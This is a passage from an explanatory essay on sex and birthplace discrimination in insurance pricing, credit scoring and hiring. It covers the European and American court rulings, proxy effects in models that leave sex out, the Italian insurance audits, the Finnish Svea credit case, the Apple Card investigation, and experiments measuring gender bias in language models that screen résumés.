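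Shortly before the European ruling, the Association of British Insurers argued that private insurance depends on prices that reflect risk, and that insurers use sex only where it makes those prices more accurate (ABI 2010). This argument reflects a worry about adverse selection. If everyone pays the average price, low-risk people overpay and some of them leave, which raises the average claim among those who remain, and therefore the price. The worry is weaker for basic car insurance than for life insurance, because the law requires drivers to have it and a careful driver can leave only by giving up the car.

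Insurers also disagree about whether men or women are the higher risk. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, cites tests in which one insurer gave women a discount while another in the same market charged them extra. GEICO almost always treated women as the higher risk, and State Farm almost never did. The two companies may attract different customers, but a woman who gets a quote from both could reasonably doubt that her sex predicts much about her driving.

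### Two rulings against accurate statistics

The Department of Water and Power in Los Angeles required women to pay more into its employee pension fund than men, because women on average live longer and draw their pensions for longer. Both sides accepted that this was true of women as a group, but the employees won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). The court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects employees as individuals, and many women die sooner than the average man. Schanze notes in *Injustice by Generalization* that in 1983 the court applied the same rule to pension payouts.

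Manhart applied to employers, not to companies that sell insurance to the public. *Gendered Market Devices* (2024) notes that the United States banned sex discrimination in employment, housing and credit in the 1960s and 1970s but passed no federal law against it in car insurance pricing. That decision is left to the states, and only a few forbid car insurers to price by sex, including Montana, Massachusetts and, since 2019, California.

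The European case began with two Belgian men who paid more for life insurance than women of the same age and health. They went to court with the consumer association Test-Achats, after which the case is named. A 2004 EU directive already banned differences in premiums based on sex, but it let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2011) declared this exception invalid from 21 December 2012.

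*Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) explains that the court ruled as it did because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires equality between men and women, and an exception without a time limit might have let insurers charge them differently forever. The court did not find the statistics wrong. The exception had covered only accurate statistics, so the ruling ended accurate sorting by sex.

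Schanze, a German law professor, thinks the judges avoided the harder question. The directive contradicted itself by calling the use of sex discriminatory and then allowing it. The court deleted the exception without asking whether the general ban made sense for insurance, where men are the higher risk in life cover.

Both rulings fit what Thiery and Van Schoubroeck call the individualistic approach, in which nobody may be treated differently for belonging to a group. They contrast it with the group approach that insurers prefer, as Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) report in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* Taken literally, the individualistic approach would rule out nearly all insurance pricing, since drivers of large cars and residents of a postcode are groups too, so anyone who uses it to ban pricing by sex must explain why sex is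 special. The common answer that people cannot choose their sex applies equally to age, which European insurers may still use to set prices under different legal rules.

### The insurers' reply

Insurers objected that the ban would make some customers pay for others. Maggie Craig, then acting head of the Association of British Insurers, said that using sex gives both men and women "a more accurate price", according to Insurance Age's *Insurance industry dismayed by ECJ ruling*. Under a single price set between the old two, young women pay part of young men's car claims. With pension annuities, men subsidise women, who used to receive less per month for the same money.

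This is true, but pricing by sex also involves a cross-subsidy. A careful young man who pays the young men's rate is paying for the crashes of reckless young men, and he cannot learn from the insurer's statistics how much. That subsidy remains even when the rate is accurate for young men as a group, and the ban adds another one.

The industry also argued that customers would pay more in total under unisex prices. Aseervatham and colleagues cite estimates by the consultancy Oxera that put the unisex car premium in Belgium and the Netherlands above the weighted average of the old premiums for men and women. Possible reasons are the cost of new price lists and computer systems, and a margin for not knowing which customers would come and go. Most of this looks like a transition cost. Schanze cites a newspaper report from January 2013, headlined "More expensive for all", which described small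 savings for the sex that had paid more and some steep rises for the other. But the ban had been in effect for only three weeks, which is too soon to separate a lasting cost from insurers' caution or from their taking the opportunity to raise prices.

### Why leaving sex out does not remove it

The simplest way to obey the ban is to delete sex from the model. Suppose that an insurer expects claims of 600 a year from every man and 400 from every woman, whatever car they drive. Men drive 80% of the sports cars and 30% of the small cars, and there are equally many of each. Once the insurer deletes sex, its model can only learn the average claim for each type of car:

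sports car = 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560

small car = 0.3 × 600 + 0.7 × 400 = 460

The two cars are equally safe, yet the sports car costs 100 more to insure than the small car. The whole difference arises because men are more likely to drive the sports car. Women pay about 482 on average and men about 533, so about a quarter of the original gap of 200 remains. A woman with a sports car now pays 160 more than her expected claims, and a man with a small car pays 140 less than his.

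Lindholm and colleagues have proposed a price that removes this effect. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) recalls their three definitions. The "best-estimate" price uses everything, including sex. The "unawareness" price is that of the blind model. To get the "discrimination-free" price, the insurer first estimates the claims of men and women separately for each type of car, then averages the two figures using the share of men and women among all drivers, here 55% and 45%:

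price for any car = 0.55 × 600 + 0.45 × 400 = 510

| | Sports car | Small car |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate price, man | 600 | 600 |
| Best-estimate price, woman | 400 | 400 |
| Blind ("unawareness") price, anyone | 560 | 460 |
| "Discrimination-free" price, anyone | 510 | 510 |

The discrimination-free price differs from the blind model's price only in how it weights the two estimates. The blind model weights them by the sex mix among drivers of that car, so the car serves as a clue to the driver's sex. The discrimination-free price uses the same mix for every car, so the car no longer affects the price in this way. The insurer collects 510 per driver on average either way.

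This method still lets insurers charge for real differences between cars. If sports cars added 100 to everyone's claims, the blind model would charge 660 for a sports car and 460 for any other car. Half of that 200 difference would be due to the car and half to sex. The discrimination-free prices would be 610 and 510. Women would still pay about 50 less than men on average, because fewer of them drive sports cars. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) makes the related general point that prices can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups.

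Someone also has to choose the weights. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) mentions the overall mix as the usual choice but allows other weights that society finds justified. With equal weights for men and women, the price in the first example would be 500, and the insurer would lose 10 on each policy unless it raised all its prices.

Like the repairs to the Austrian model, this method needs data on each person's sex. European insurers are allowed to collect it, because the ban covers differences in premiums and the European Commission's guidelines let insurers keep the information for other purposes, such as monitoring their mix of customers. The method is much harder to use for traits that companies are not allowed to ask about, as is often the case for lenders.

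The guidelines do not require this calculation. They permit inputs that correlate with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right", and give engine size as an example. The car fails that test in the first version of the example but passes in the second, even though half of its effect on the blind price is due to sex. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that pricing by shoe size would be unlawful, and that charging builders more might be indirect discrimination against men.

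### How much proxies matter in practice

Aseervatham and colleagues tried to measure the effect using a German insurer's prices from 2011, the last full year before the ban. They looked at single-driver liability policies held by about 25,000 men and 13,000 women. Women aged 21 to 25 paid €129 less than men with the same car, mileage and other characteristics. Between 26 and 65 the difference was small, and at 71 to 75 women paid €37 more.

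The researchers compared the prices of a blind model with those of a method by Pope and Sydnor, which averages over sex much as Lindholm and colleagues do. The prices were almost identical for most ages but differed for young and old drivers, most of all for young women, who would pay less under the blind model than under a truly neutral price. Differences between men's and women's cars explain much of this. Among people aged 21 to 25, the men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power and the women's 59, so engine power was a fairly good clue to sex.

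The blind model reproduced the insurer's prices nearly as well as the full one, with a correlation of 0.836 instead of 0.838. Aseervatham and colleagues take this as further evidence that other inputs replace sex. The evidence is weak, because fewer than 8% of the women and 3% of the men were under 26, and sex made little difference to most of the others' prices, so leaving it out would have had little effect on the correlation anyway. The study also predicts insurers' response to the ban rather than observing it.

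People in Britain have mostly relied on price quotes for that. Early surveys suggest that the gap between men's and women's premiums narrowed after the ruling, although critics have claimed that the ruling backfired and the gap widened. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* reports a survey by the AA, a motoring organisation, which found that premiums for women aged 17 to 22 rose by about 12% while young men's hardly moved. Gil-Bazo cites a study by the comparison website GoCompare, based on 7 million quotes between November 2012 and November 2013. It found that premiums fell by £146 overall and by £59 for women, so men's must have fallen by more. Premiums rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9.

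Neither survey isolates the effect of the ban. Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2016), in *More for less?*, note that Britain also changed its law on personal injury claims in April 2013 to reduce legal costs and fraud, which affected premiums in the same months. A later widening of the average gap would be just as hard to interpret. If men drive more powerful cars over longer distances, their average quote will be higher even at an insurer that ignores sex, and a gap measured in pounds grows when all prices rise by the same percentage.

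Occupation is a suspected proxy for sex because some jobs are held mostly by men and others mostly by women. According to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the rating agency Fitch defended the use of occupation by citing a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, most of them men, got lower quotes than nurses. But in 2011 British insurers could still ask for a customer's sex and did not need a proxy, so the survey is weak evidence of what they did once they could no longer ask.

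California provides better evidence, because drivers elsewhere can serve as a comparison. It banned pricing by sex from January 2019. Demirci estimates that the 15% gap between young men's and young women's premiums fell by 8 percentage points relative to older Californians, who had little gap to begin with, and by 4 points relative to young drivers in states without a ban. Young men's premiums went down and young women's went up. Both estimates imply that the ban closed only part of the gap. They come from an early draft and rely on answers to a national spending survey, and the difference between them gives some idea of how uncertain they are.

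American insurers must file their pricing rules with the states, so Demirci could also check those rules for proxies. After the ban, insurers gave more weight to inputs that predict sex. Their risk scores for types of car that young men tend to drive rose by up to 20%. As in the example of the woman with the sports car, people with such cars paid up to 10% more, whatever their own sex and driving record.

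### The Italian audits

Researchers can also test insurers by requesting quotes for invented drivers who differ in only one trait. In Italy they have tested both birthplace and sex this way. A 2010 lawsuit there concerned a Tunisian citizen, resident in Italy since 1992, whose quote included a 30% surcharge for his citizenship. The state anti-discrimination office then asked insurers to charge Italians and foreigners the same. In 2014 the insurance supervisor, IVASS, went further and invited companies to stop considering country of birth, though its letter was not legally binding.

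*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sex and birthplace affected quotes. In July 2020 the researchers entered 2,160 driver profiles into a popular comparison website, covering the possible combinations of two sexes, six birthplaces and several ages, cities of residence, cars, mileages and claims histories. They received 19,608 quotes from nine companies. They requested quotes for each set of twelve profiles that differed only in sex or birthplace one after another, in random order, so that a general change in prices would not be mistaken for discrimination. They also repeated some requests exactly, and in 89% of these control pairs the average of the five cheapest quotes differed by no more than €5.

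*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit with data from January 2024. Its 7,680 requests returned more than 42,000 quotes from six companies. The table gives the median surcharge in euros when all other entries are the same.

| Comparison | 2021 audit, cheapest quote | 2021 audit, average of five cheapest | 2025 audit, cheapest quote | 2025 audit, average of five cheapest |
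|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | 10 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | 27 | 53 | 29 | 113 |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | 17 | 39 | – | – |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | 57 | 84 | – | – |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | 56 | 78 | – | – |
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | – | – | 125 | 252 |
| Born in China, not Milan | – | – | 103 | 128 |
| Woman, not man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Despite the European ban and the zeros for sex, sex did affect the quotes people saw in the 2021 audit, though in no consistent direction. Only 39% of the pairs that differed in sex alone had five-quote averages within €5 of each other. In the middle 90% of these pairs, the woman's average ranged from €173 lower than the man's to €187 higher. Some of this difference came from missing offers. In the pairs where women did worst on the cheapest quote, the company with the man's best price was usually absent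 from the woman's results. By 2024 the share of pairs within €5 had doubled to 78%, which suggests that sex now matters less often, though the share was still higher among the control pairs, at 98%.

Birthplace, by contrast, nearly always raised the price for the same people. The largest gaps in the 2021 audit came from a check on one company's own website, where drivers born in Ghana or Laos paid a median of €213 more than drivers born in Milan, and in the worst cases over €1,000 more. The check covered 32-year-olds with good claims histories, so they were not otherwise unusual customers.

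This surcharge is hard to defend with statistics. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so the company can have had very few Laotian-born customers to learn from. The figures for Ghana and Laos on its website were also identical, which suggests that it priced distant countries as a single category. One insurer had told the anti-discrimination office that birthplace stood for the country where a person learned to drive, under different traffic rules. But the website asked for the year of arrival in Italy, and the researchers had set it two years before the driver got a licence. Four of the nine companies on the comparison website did not appear to use sex or birthplace, so an insurer can evidently do business without them.

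The audits establish that discrimination by birthplace continued for years after the supervisor's letter, but the differences in the table don't establish that it got worse. The two audits tested different foreign countries, and the later one had fewer companies, left out 18-year-olds and added profiles of people who were unemployed or had no qualifications. Only Rome and Naples appear in both. For a driver born in Naples, the surcharge on the cheapest quote barely changed, while the surcharge on the five-quote average doubled. Large gaps also persisted. In one pair in twenty, the driver born in Morocco faced a five-quote average at least €1,187 higher.

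### What matched profiles can prove

If the two requests in a matched pair have the same car, claims history and other details but different birthplaces, and their prices differ by far more than those in the control pairs, birthplace caused the difference. Fabris and colleagues chose this test because it detects direct use of the trait, which the rules forbid.

For the same reason, the method cannot detect proxies. An insurer using the blind model from the example would pass the test for sex, because it charges a man and a woman with the same sports car 560 each. To find the proxy, an auditor would need the model itself or the company's claims data broken down by sex. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) is among the papers developing ways to measure proxy discrimination in fitted price models.

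Matched profiles also cannot show whether a surcharge accurately reflects drivers' claims. The second audit used Morocco and China as birthplaces because their citizens form the largest African and Asian communities in Italy. Insurers might therefore have enough records to estimate those drivers' claims properly, but the audit has data only on prices, so it cannot test this. It also does not measure how much real customers lose, because the invented drivers are not a representative sample and people do not buy every policy they are quoted.

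Birthplace and nationality can differ. The Italian websites ask where a driver was born, so a driver adopted from Ghana who has been an Italian citizen since infancy pays the surcharge, while a Ghanaian citizen born in Milan does not. Most people born abroad hold a foreign passport, so birthplace is a good proxy for citizenship, and IVASS treated it as one that insurers should drop. But drivers born in Naples who live in Milan also pay more than their neighbours, even though they are usually just as Italian.

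## Credit scoring: group statistics, and models that may not see sex

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in Finland because of a score based on other people's debts. It did not ask what he earned. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish, lived in a thinly populated rural area and wanted to buy building materials online. When he asked for the reason, the company first replied that it did not have to give one.

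### The Finnish ruling

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. The man had no payment defaults in Svea's own records or in the credit register, so the scoring system rated him by his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The larger the share of a group that had bad credit records, the fewer points its members received.

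Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The applicant's rural address also counted against him. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Scoring him this way amounts to setting λ, the weight on a person's own record in Phelps's formula, close to zero.

The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against Svea in 2018. It accepted that a lender may check whether customers can repay. But in its view this means examining the customer's own credit history, income and assets, and a lender may not decide solely on the basis of how other people have behaved. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, set out what the tribunal thought of each trait:

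- **Sex:** EU law already prohibited its use as a risk factor in financial services.
- **Mother tongue:** sorting by language in effect sorts people by ethnic origin. Speakers of minority languages other than Swedish fared worse still.
- **Place of residence:** Svea had not shown that living in a certain area says anything about one resident's ability to repay.
- **Age:** Svea's use of it was unjustified, but a lender might have good reason to consider age when assessing young people.

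Better figures might have overcome the objection to using place of residence. The tribunal ruled out using sex even though men did default more often than women, so better figures could not have changed that ruling.

The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable if Svea continued it. Svea's country manager said that the company supported equality but had to be free to make its own assessment, and that no outside body should define its credit criteria. The company said it would appeal but never did. In a separate case, the data protection ombudsman ordered Svea to explain to the applicant how its automated decisions worked, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

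The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, concluded from the case that "anybody can be discriminated against", according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The applicant was a man who spoke the majority language, so IBM's formulation about privileged groups would hardly cover him. Yet he lost the loan because of his sex and language, with nothing in his own record against him. A refused online purchase may be a small matter compared with being shut out of jobs and housing, but that affects only how badly Svea wronged him. A rule that protected only minorities would, oddly, have prohibited the language points when they put a Russian speaker below a Finnish speaker, but allowed them when they put a Finnish speaker below a Swedish speaker.

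The tribunal's contrast between the individual and the statistics is less clear than it sounds, because judging a customer by income also relies on statistics about whether other people with similar incomes repaid. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), gave banks a more workable version of the rule. Banks may use statistical comparisons to complement verified information about a customer's income and finances, but they may not use sex at all.

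### How withholding sex can hurt women

The ban on using sex helps men like the Finnish applicant, but it can prevent some women from getting loans. If women repay more reliably than men with identical credit files, a lender that may not consider sex cannot take that difference into account.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated this effect in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. They trained traditional statistical models, such as logistic regression, and more flexible machine learning models on a large public data set of non-mortgage loans from Home Credit, an international online lender. They did this under three sets of legal rules, which Ovchinnikov describes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*.

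| Where such rules apply | May the lender record sex? | May the lending model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| EU countries and Canada | Yes | No |
| United States | No | No |

Withholding sex increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times, by the researchers' measure, and reduced profit by about 0.25% because the lender made fewer loans.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose that 1,000 past borrowers had the same income, the same kind of job and three years of work experience. Of the 200 women among them 4% defaulted, and of the 800 men 9% did. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 7%. If the model uses sex, it gives women an estimate of 4% and men 9%, so the lender approves the women and refuses the men. A blind model can learn only the average for everyone with this file:

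(200 × 4% + 800 × 9%) ÷ 1,000 = 8%

The lender now refuses everyone, including the women, who are safe enough by its own standard. The lender loses good customers, and the men gain nothing.

With 800 women and 200 men, the average risk would be 5%, and the lender would approve everyone, including men whose risk is 9%. A model that cannot see sex moves each person's estimated risk towards the rate of whichever sex is more common in the records. This matters because, according to Ovchinnikov, about 80% of past borrowers worldwide are men.

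The 2.8-fold increase comes from comparing hit rates, here the share of approved applicants who repay, not from counting how many women were refused. The example can be extended with another 1,000 borrowers, again 200 women and 800 men, who have five years of experience. If 2% of these women and 6% of these men default, the average is 5.2%, and a lender that can't see sex approves them all. Approved women then repay in 98% of cases and approved men in 94%. If the model may use sex, the women with three years of experience also get loans, and the women's hit rate falls to 97%. The gap narrows from four points to three because the lender no longer holds women to a stricter standard. The remaining three points exist even though the same 7% limit applies to everyone, so a gap in hit rates is an imperfect measure of discrimination.

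The machine learning models discriminated less than the traditional ones and were more profitable. In the traditional models, the harm arises much as in the example. Kelley and colleagues attribute the harm in machine learning models to developers constructing and selecting different inputs when they lack data on sex. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) quotes an earlier version of the study, which found that inputs relying on sex were on average 19 times more important for women than for men.

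### Repairs that keep sex out of the decision

European lenders may record sex, so they can rebalance the training data without giving the model an applicant's sex. In the example, a developer could count each woman's record four times, which would make the two sexes equal in number and lower the average default risk for applicants with three years of experience to 6.5%. The lender would then approve the women, but also the men with a 9% risk of default. Kelley and colleagues found that this method and its reverse, dropping some of the men's records, reduced discrimination, with varying losses of accuracy and profit.

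A lender that works in several countries could also train a second model where it is allowed to record sex, and use it to guess the sex of applicants elsewhere. In the study by Kelley and colleagues, these guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. Kelley and colleagues present their methods as legally permissible, but this one may be legally risky. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that in Britain, using an input that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic can count as direct discrimination. The guesses don't correspond exactly to sex, but their only purpose is to substitute for it.

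### Other evidence on blind lending

The study simulated decisions on one company's past loans, so its figures may not hold for today's lenders. An earlier study of a different kind of lending supports its main result. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, analysed about 79,000 car loans that a European bank made between 2003 and 2009. Women took out 27% of the loans. They missed two monthly payments in a row on 1.3% of their loans, while men did so on 1.8% of theirs. With the other inputs equal, a woman's odds of default were about 37% lower than a man's.

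Removing sex from the model barely changed its accuracy. On records held back from training, the models with and without sex each ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 89% of the time. Proxies for sex made up for the missing input. For example, working in a mostly female occupation counted more in an applicant's favour after sex was removed.

But the two models would have rejected different people. Because husbands often apply for a couple's loan, the researchers compared only unmarried customers. The table shows what would happen if the lender rejected 60% of them.

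| | Unmarried women rejected | Unmarried men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model with sex | 45% | 71% |
| Model without sex | 54% | 65% |

The model without access to applicants' sex would reject nine more women in every hundred than the model with it, while the lender's losses from bad loans would be about the same. A 60% rejection rate is a test of the models and not a realistic lending policy, since all these people had received loans and fewer than 2% of the bank's borrowers defaulted. Women lose out in this case because they repay more reliably than men with the same file. Where they repay less reliably, hiding sex from the model helps them.

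Andreeva and Matuszyk also tried removing marital status, income and occupation, the inputs most directly connected with sex. This did make the model significantly less accurate. A lender could avoid unequal rejection rates by building separate models for men and women and accepting the same share of each, but it would have to use applicants' sex openly.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) is more favourable to blind models. In a database of retail borrowers, a model that used sex failed the researchers' tests for gender discrimination, while most models without it passed, whichever fairness measure the researchers used. This need not contradict the other studies. The blind model in the example gives everyone with the same file the same answer, so it would pass a test that compares men and women with equal files. It would do worse in a test that compares how reliably those men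 and women repay.

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), researchers trained a model on financial inputs alone and found that they still affected women's and men's scores differently. One of the strongest inputs was the borrower's existing credit limit, which partly reflects an earlier lender's judgment of them. This is good evidence that financial data carry information about sex, but it does not show that women's scores were worse than their repayment justified.

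Some lenders do not look into inequality between men and women at all. *Mindsets and Management* (2025) describes online lenders that trust the data to be objective, avoid considering sex because of regulation, or regard the inequality as someone else's responsibility.

Kelley and colleagues want the law to let lenders record sex, at least to measure discrimination, and to hold lenders accountable for how they use it. In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst urged caution. He warned that if lenders could put sex and race into their models, some could use this data to discriminate in ways that regulators would struggle to detect. He also worried about harm to trans and nonbinary people, whom a model that recognizes only two sexes may misjudge. His concern about hidden discrimination is a weaker objection to a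 rule that lets lenders use sex to test their models but not to make lending decisions.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, said it did not know applicants' sex or marital status. Within days it raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

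The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through neutral rules with unequal effects. The bank could also give lawful reasons, such as debts, income or missed payments, for its decision on each person who complained to the regulator.

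Lenders assess each person's own credit record, although the couples had assumed that sharing their money entitled them to the same terms. The spouses' records typically differed. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Someone who has managed many kinds of debt may get a higher limit than someone who has always paid off a single card on time.

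The regulator did criticise the bank for poor customer service. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal against their limit, and staff could not explain the decisions to them. American law required an explanation only when a lender refused credit, not when it offered a low limit.

The investigation doesn't establish that the Apple Card's blind model harmed women, although Ovchinnikov presents the card as an illustration of how such models do. A difference between two spouses with different records is little evidence of how the model treats women in general. The regression doesn't rule out the harm that Kelley and colleagues describe either, because a blind model would normally give similar results to men and women with similar files. An analyst could look for that harm by checking whether women repay more often than men with the same score. This requires only each borrower's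 score, sex and repayment record, and the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing bias in algorithmic decisions cannot rely on blind approaches* describes a test with such data as very simple.

The regulator also warned that lawful inputs can carry past discrimination forward. American women typically needed a man to co-sign for credit before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, which barred lenders from relying on sex and marital status and restricted their use of age. If a couple today puts the mortgage in the husband's name only, the payments help his credit record but not hers, even if she makes half of them.

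### What lenders could ask instead

As Phelps's formula implies, a lender with more reliable information about an applicant gains less from group averages. The Finnish tribunal listed the information it had in mind: income, spending, debts, assets, guarantees for other people's loans, and whether the applicant's job is permanent or temporary.

Collecting and checking all this takes time, and the customer has to reveal it. Someone who wants to pay for building materials in instalments may not want to send their bank statements and employment contract to a shop's lender. Pimiä acknowledged that statistical methods are often quick and inexpensive.

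Credit records are less intrusive at the time of application, because the lender can look them up, but they can be misleading. The New York State Department of Financial Services notes that payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, often do not report repaid loans. Unpaid loans frequently appear in credit reports. Payday loans can therefore damage a borrower's credit record but hardly improve it.

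Some lenders assess people with little or no credit history using other data, such as utility bills, bank transactions or web-browsing history. Goldman Sachs tried a limited version of this with the Apple Card. Applicants it would otherwise have refused for lack of a credit history could let Apple share their past purchases of Apple devices and their payment methods with the bank. Those approved received a credit limit of at most $2,500. Sharing the data could only improve their chances of getting the card, but it meant giving up some privacy. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

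More personal data can also reintroduce information about sex into a model that isn't given applicants' sex. The Center for Financial Inclusion points out that the type of phone people own and the apps they install can be proxies for sex and age. A lender that collects such data to learn more about each applicant may still end up relying on group statistics.

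## Screening job applicants: models trained on past hiring, and the Workday lawsuit

A credit model learns from whether borrowers repaid or defaulted, but a hiring model often learns from the label "hired", which records the employer's decision and any prejudice behind it. The mismatch between such a label and applicants' real ability is called label bias. It disadvantages a group when the records understate that group's ability more than other groups'.

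### Predicting a bad decision perfectly

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied to a firm, and 40 in each group could do the job well. The managers hired all 40 able men but only 20 of the able women. They turned down the other 20, whose résumés mentioned maternity leave. A developer trains a classifier on these records, and it learns to predict the managers' decisions without error.

| | Men | Women |
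|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 40 | 40 |
| Hired by the managers, and selected by the model | 40 | 20 |
| Detection rate, measured against "hired" | 100% | 100% |
| Detection rate, measured against ability | 100% | 50% |

Equalized-odds postprocessing removed most of the difference in errors between groups from the Austrian job-seeker model. It would change nothing here, because the model makes no errors when judged against the firm's records.

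Deleting sex from the inputs would not help either. No man's résumé mentions maternity leave, so a model can learn the managers' rule exactly without data on applicants' sex.

The developer would notice that the model selects 40% of men and 20% of women. But it would also select 40% of men and 20% of women if only 20 of the women had been able to do the job, and then it would be right. To tell the two situations apart, the developer needs a measure of ability that does not come from the managers' decisions.

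The firm could train the model to predict job performance instead, but it has performance records only for people it hired. It never hired a woman whose résumé mentioned maternity leave, so it has no records of how such women do the job and would have to hire some to find out. If it instead lets the model choose whom to hire and trains the next model on those choices, it creates a feedback loop in which each new set of records seems to confirm the managers' original judgment.

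### Amazon's abandoned tool

The standard example of label bias is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* gives the usual short account, in which the model learned from a decade of Amazon's hiring data, favoured men, and marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as a degree from an all-women's college.

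Nearly everything the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters article, Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Dastin reported that a team began work in 2014 on software to rate applicants from one to five stars. Within about a year, the team noticed that it did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers made the software neutral to those terms but could not rule out that it would discriminate through others, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

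Dastin's sources were anonymous people familiar with the project. Amazon published no model, data or error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the penalty was. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. There is no public evidence that any particular woman lost a job because of it. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, so it may simply have been bad at judging applicants.

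The article doesn't establish what the label was, either. It attributes the bias to most of the résumés coming from men, but that alone is not enough to produce it. If 900 men and 100 women apply and the managers hire 10% of each, the word "women's" doesn't help predict who is hired, so a classifier trained on "hired" has no basis for penalizing it. The penalty requires either a lower success rate among women in the records or a different aim, such as finding applicants who resemble the current staff. In that case, a word that is rare among current employees can count against an applicant even if the firm has always hired men and women at the same rate.

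### Experiments with language models

An employer can now use a general-purpose language model to read applications without training it on the employer's own past hiring decisions. The model has still learned from a huge amount of text by people with views about men, women and age. Researchers usually test such models as the Italian auditors tested car insurers, by changing a name and keeping everything else the same.

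Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) studied age and sex together in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*. They examined about 1.4 million online images and videos and nine language models, and found that both the media and the models portray women as younger than men across occupations. US census data show no such systematic age difference in the workforce. The researchers then had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of résumés for men and women in 54 occupations. It made the women about a year and a half younger than the men, with about a year less work experience. It also rated older men's résumés higher.

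When a model writes a résumé from only a name and an occupation, λ in Phelps's formula is zero and only the group average counts. Here the model's estimate of that average was wrong.

Several experiments in which models score or choose applicants have found a preference for women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimate that such differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points at a given score threshold.

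Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had 22 models choose between a candidate with a man's name and one with a woman's for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair of résumés appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the résumés cancelled out. The models picked the woman in 56.9% of roughly 30,800 decisions. They picked the candidate listed first in the prompt more than 60% of the time, so order affected their choices more than sex did.

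Other experiments found the opposite. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that turn résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers, then rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job description's. The models significantly favoured men's names in 52% of tests and women's in 11%. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi showed smaller open models 332,044 real job adverts and asked whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, but women's share of interviews ranged from about 1% to 87% across models.

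Part of the disagreement comes from the task the models were given. Forcing a model to choose between two candidates magnifies small differences. If it rates one at 80.1 and the other at 80.0, the first wins every time, although a tenth of a point would rarely decide who clears a fixed threshold. When Rozado had the models score each résumé on its own, the advantage for women almost disappeared. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's test, the models were given no résumés, so they had little information except the candidate's sex and the kind of job, and they tended to pick women for the occupations where women already work.

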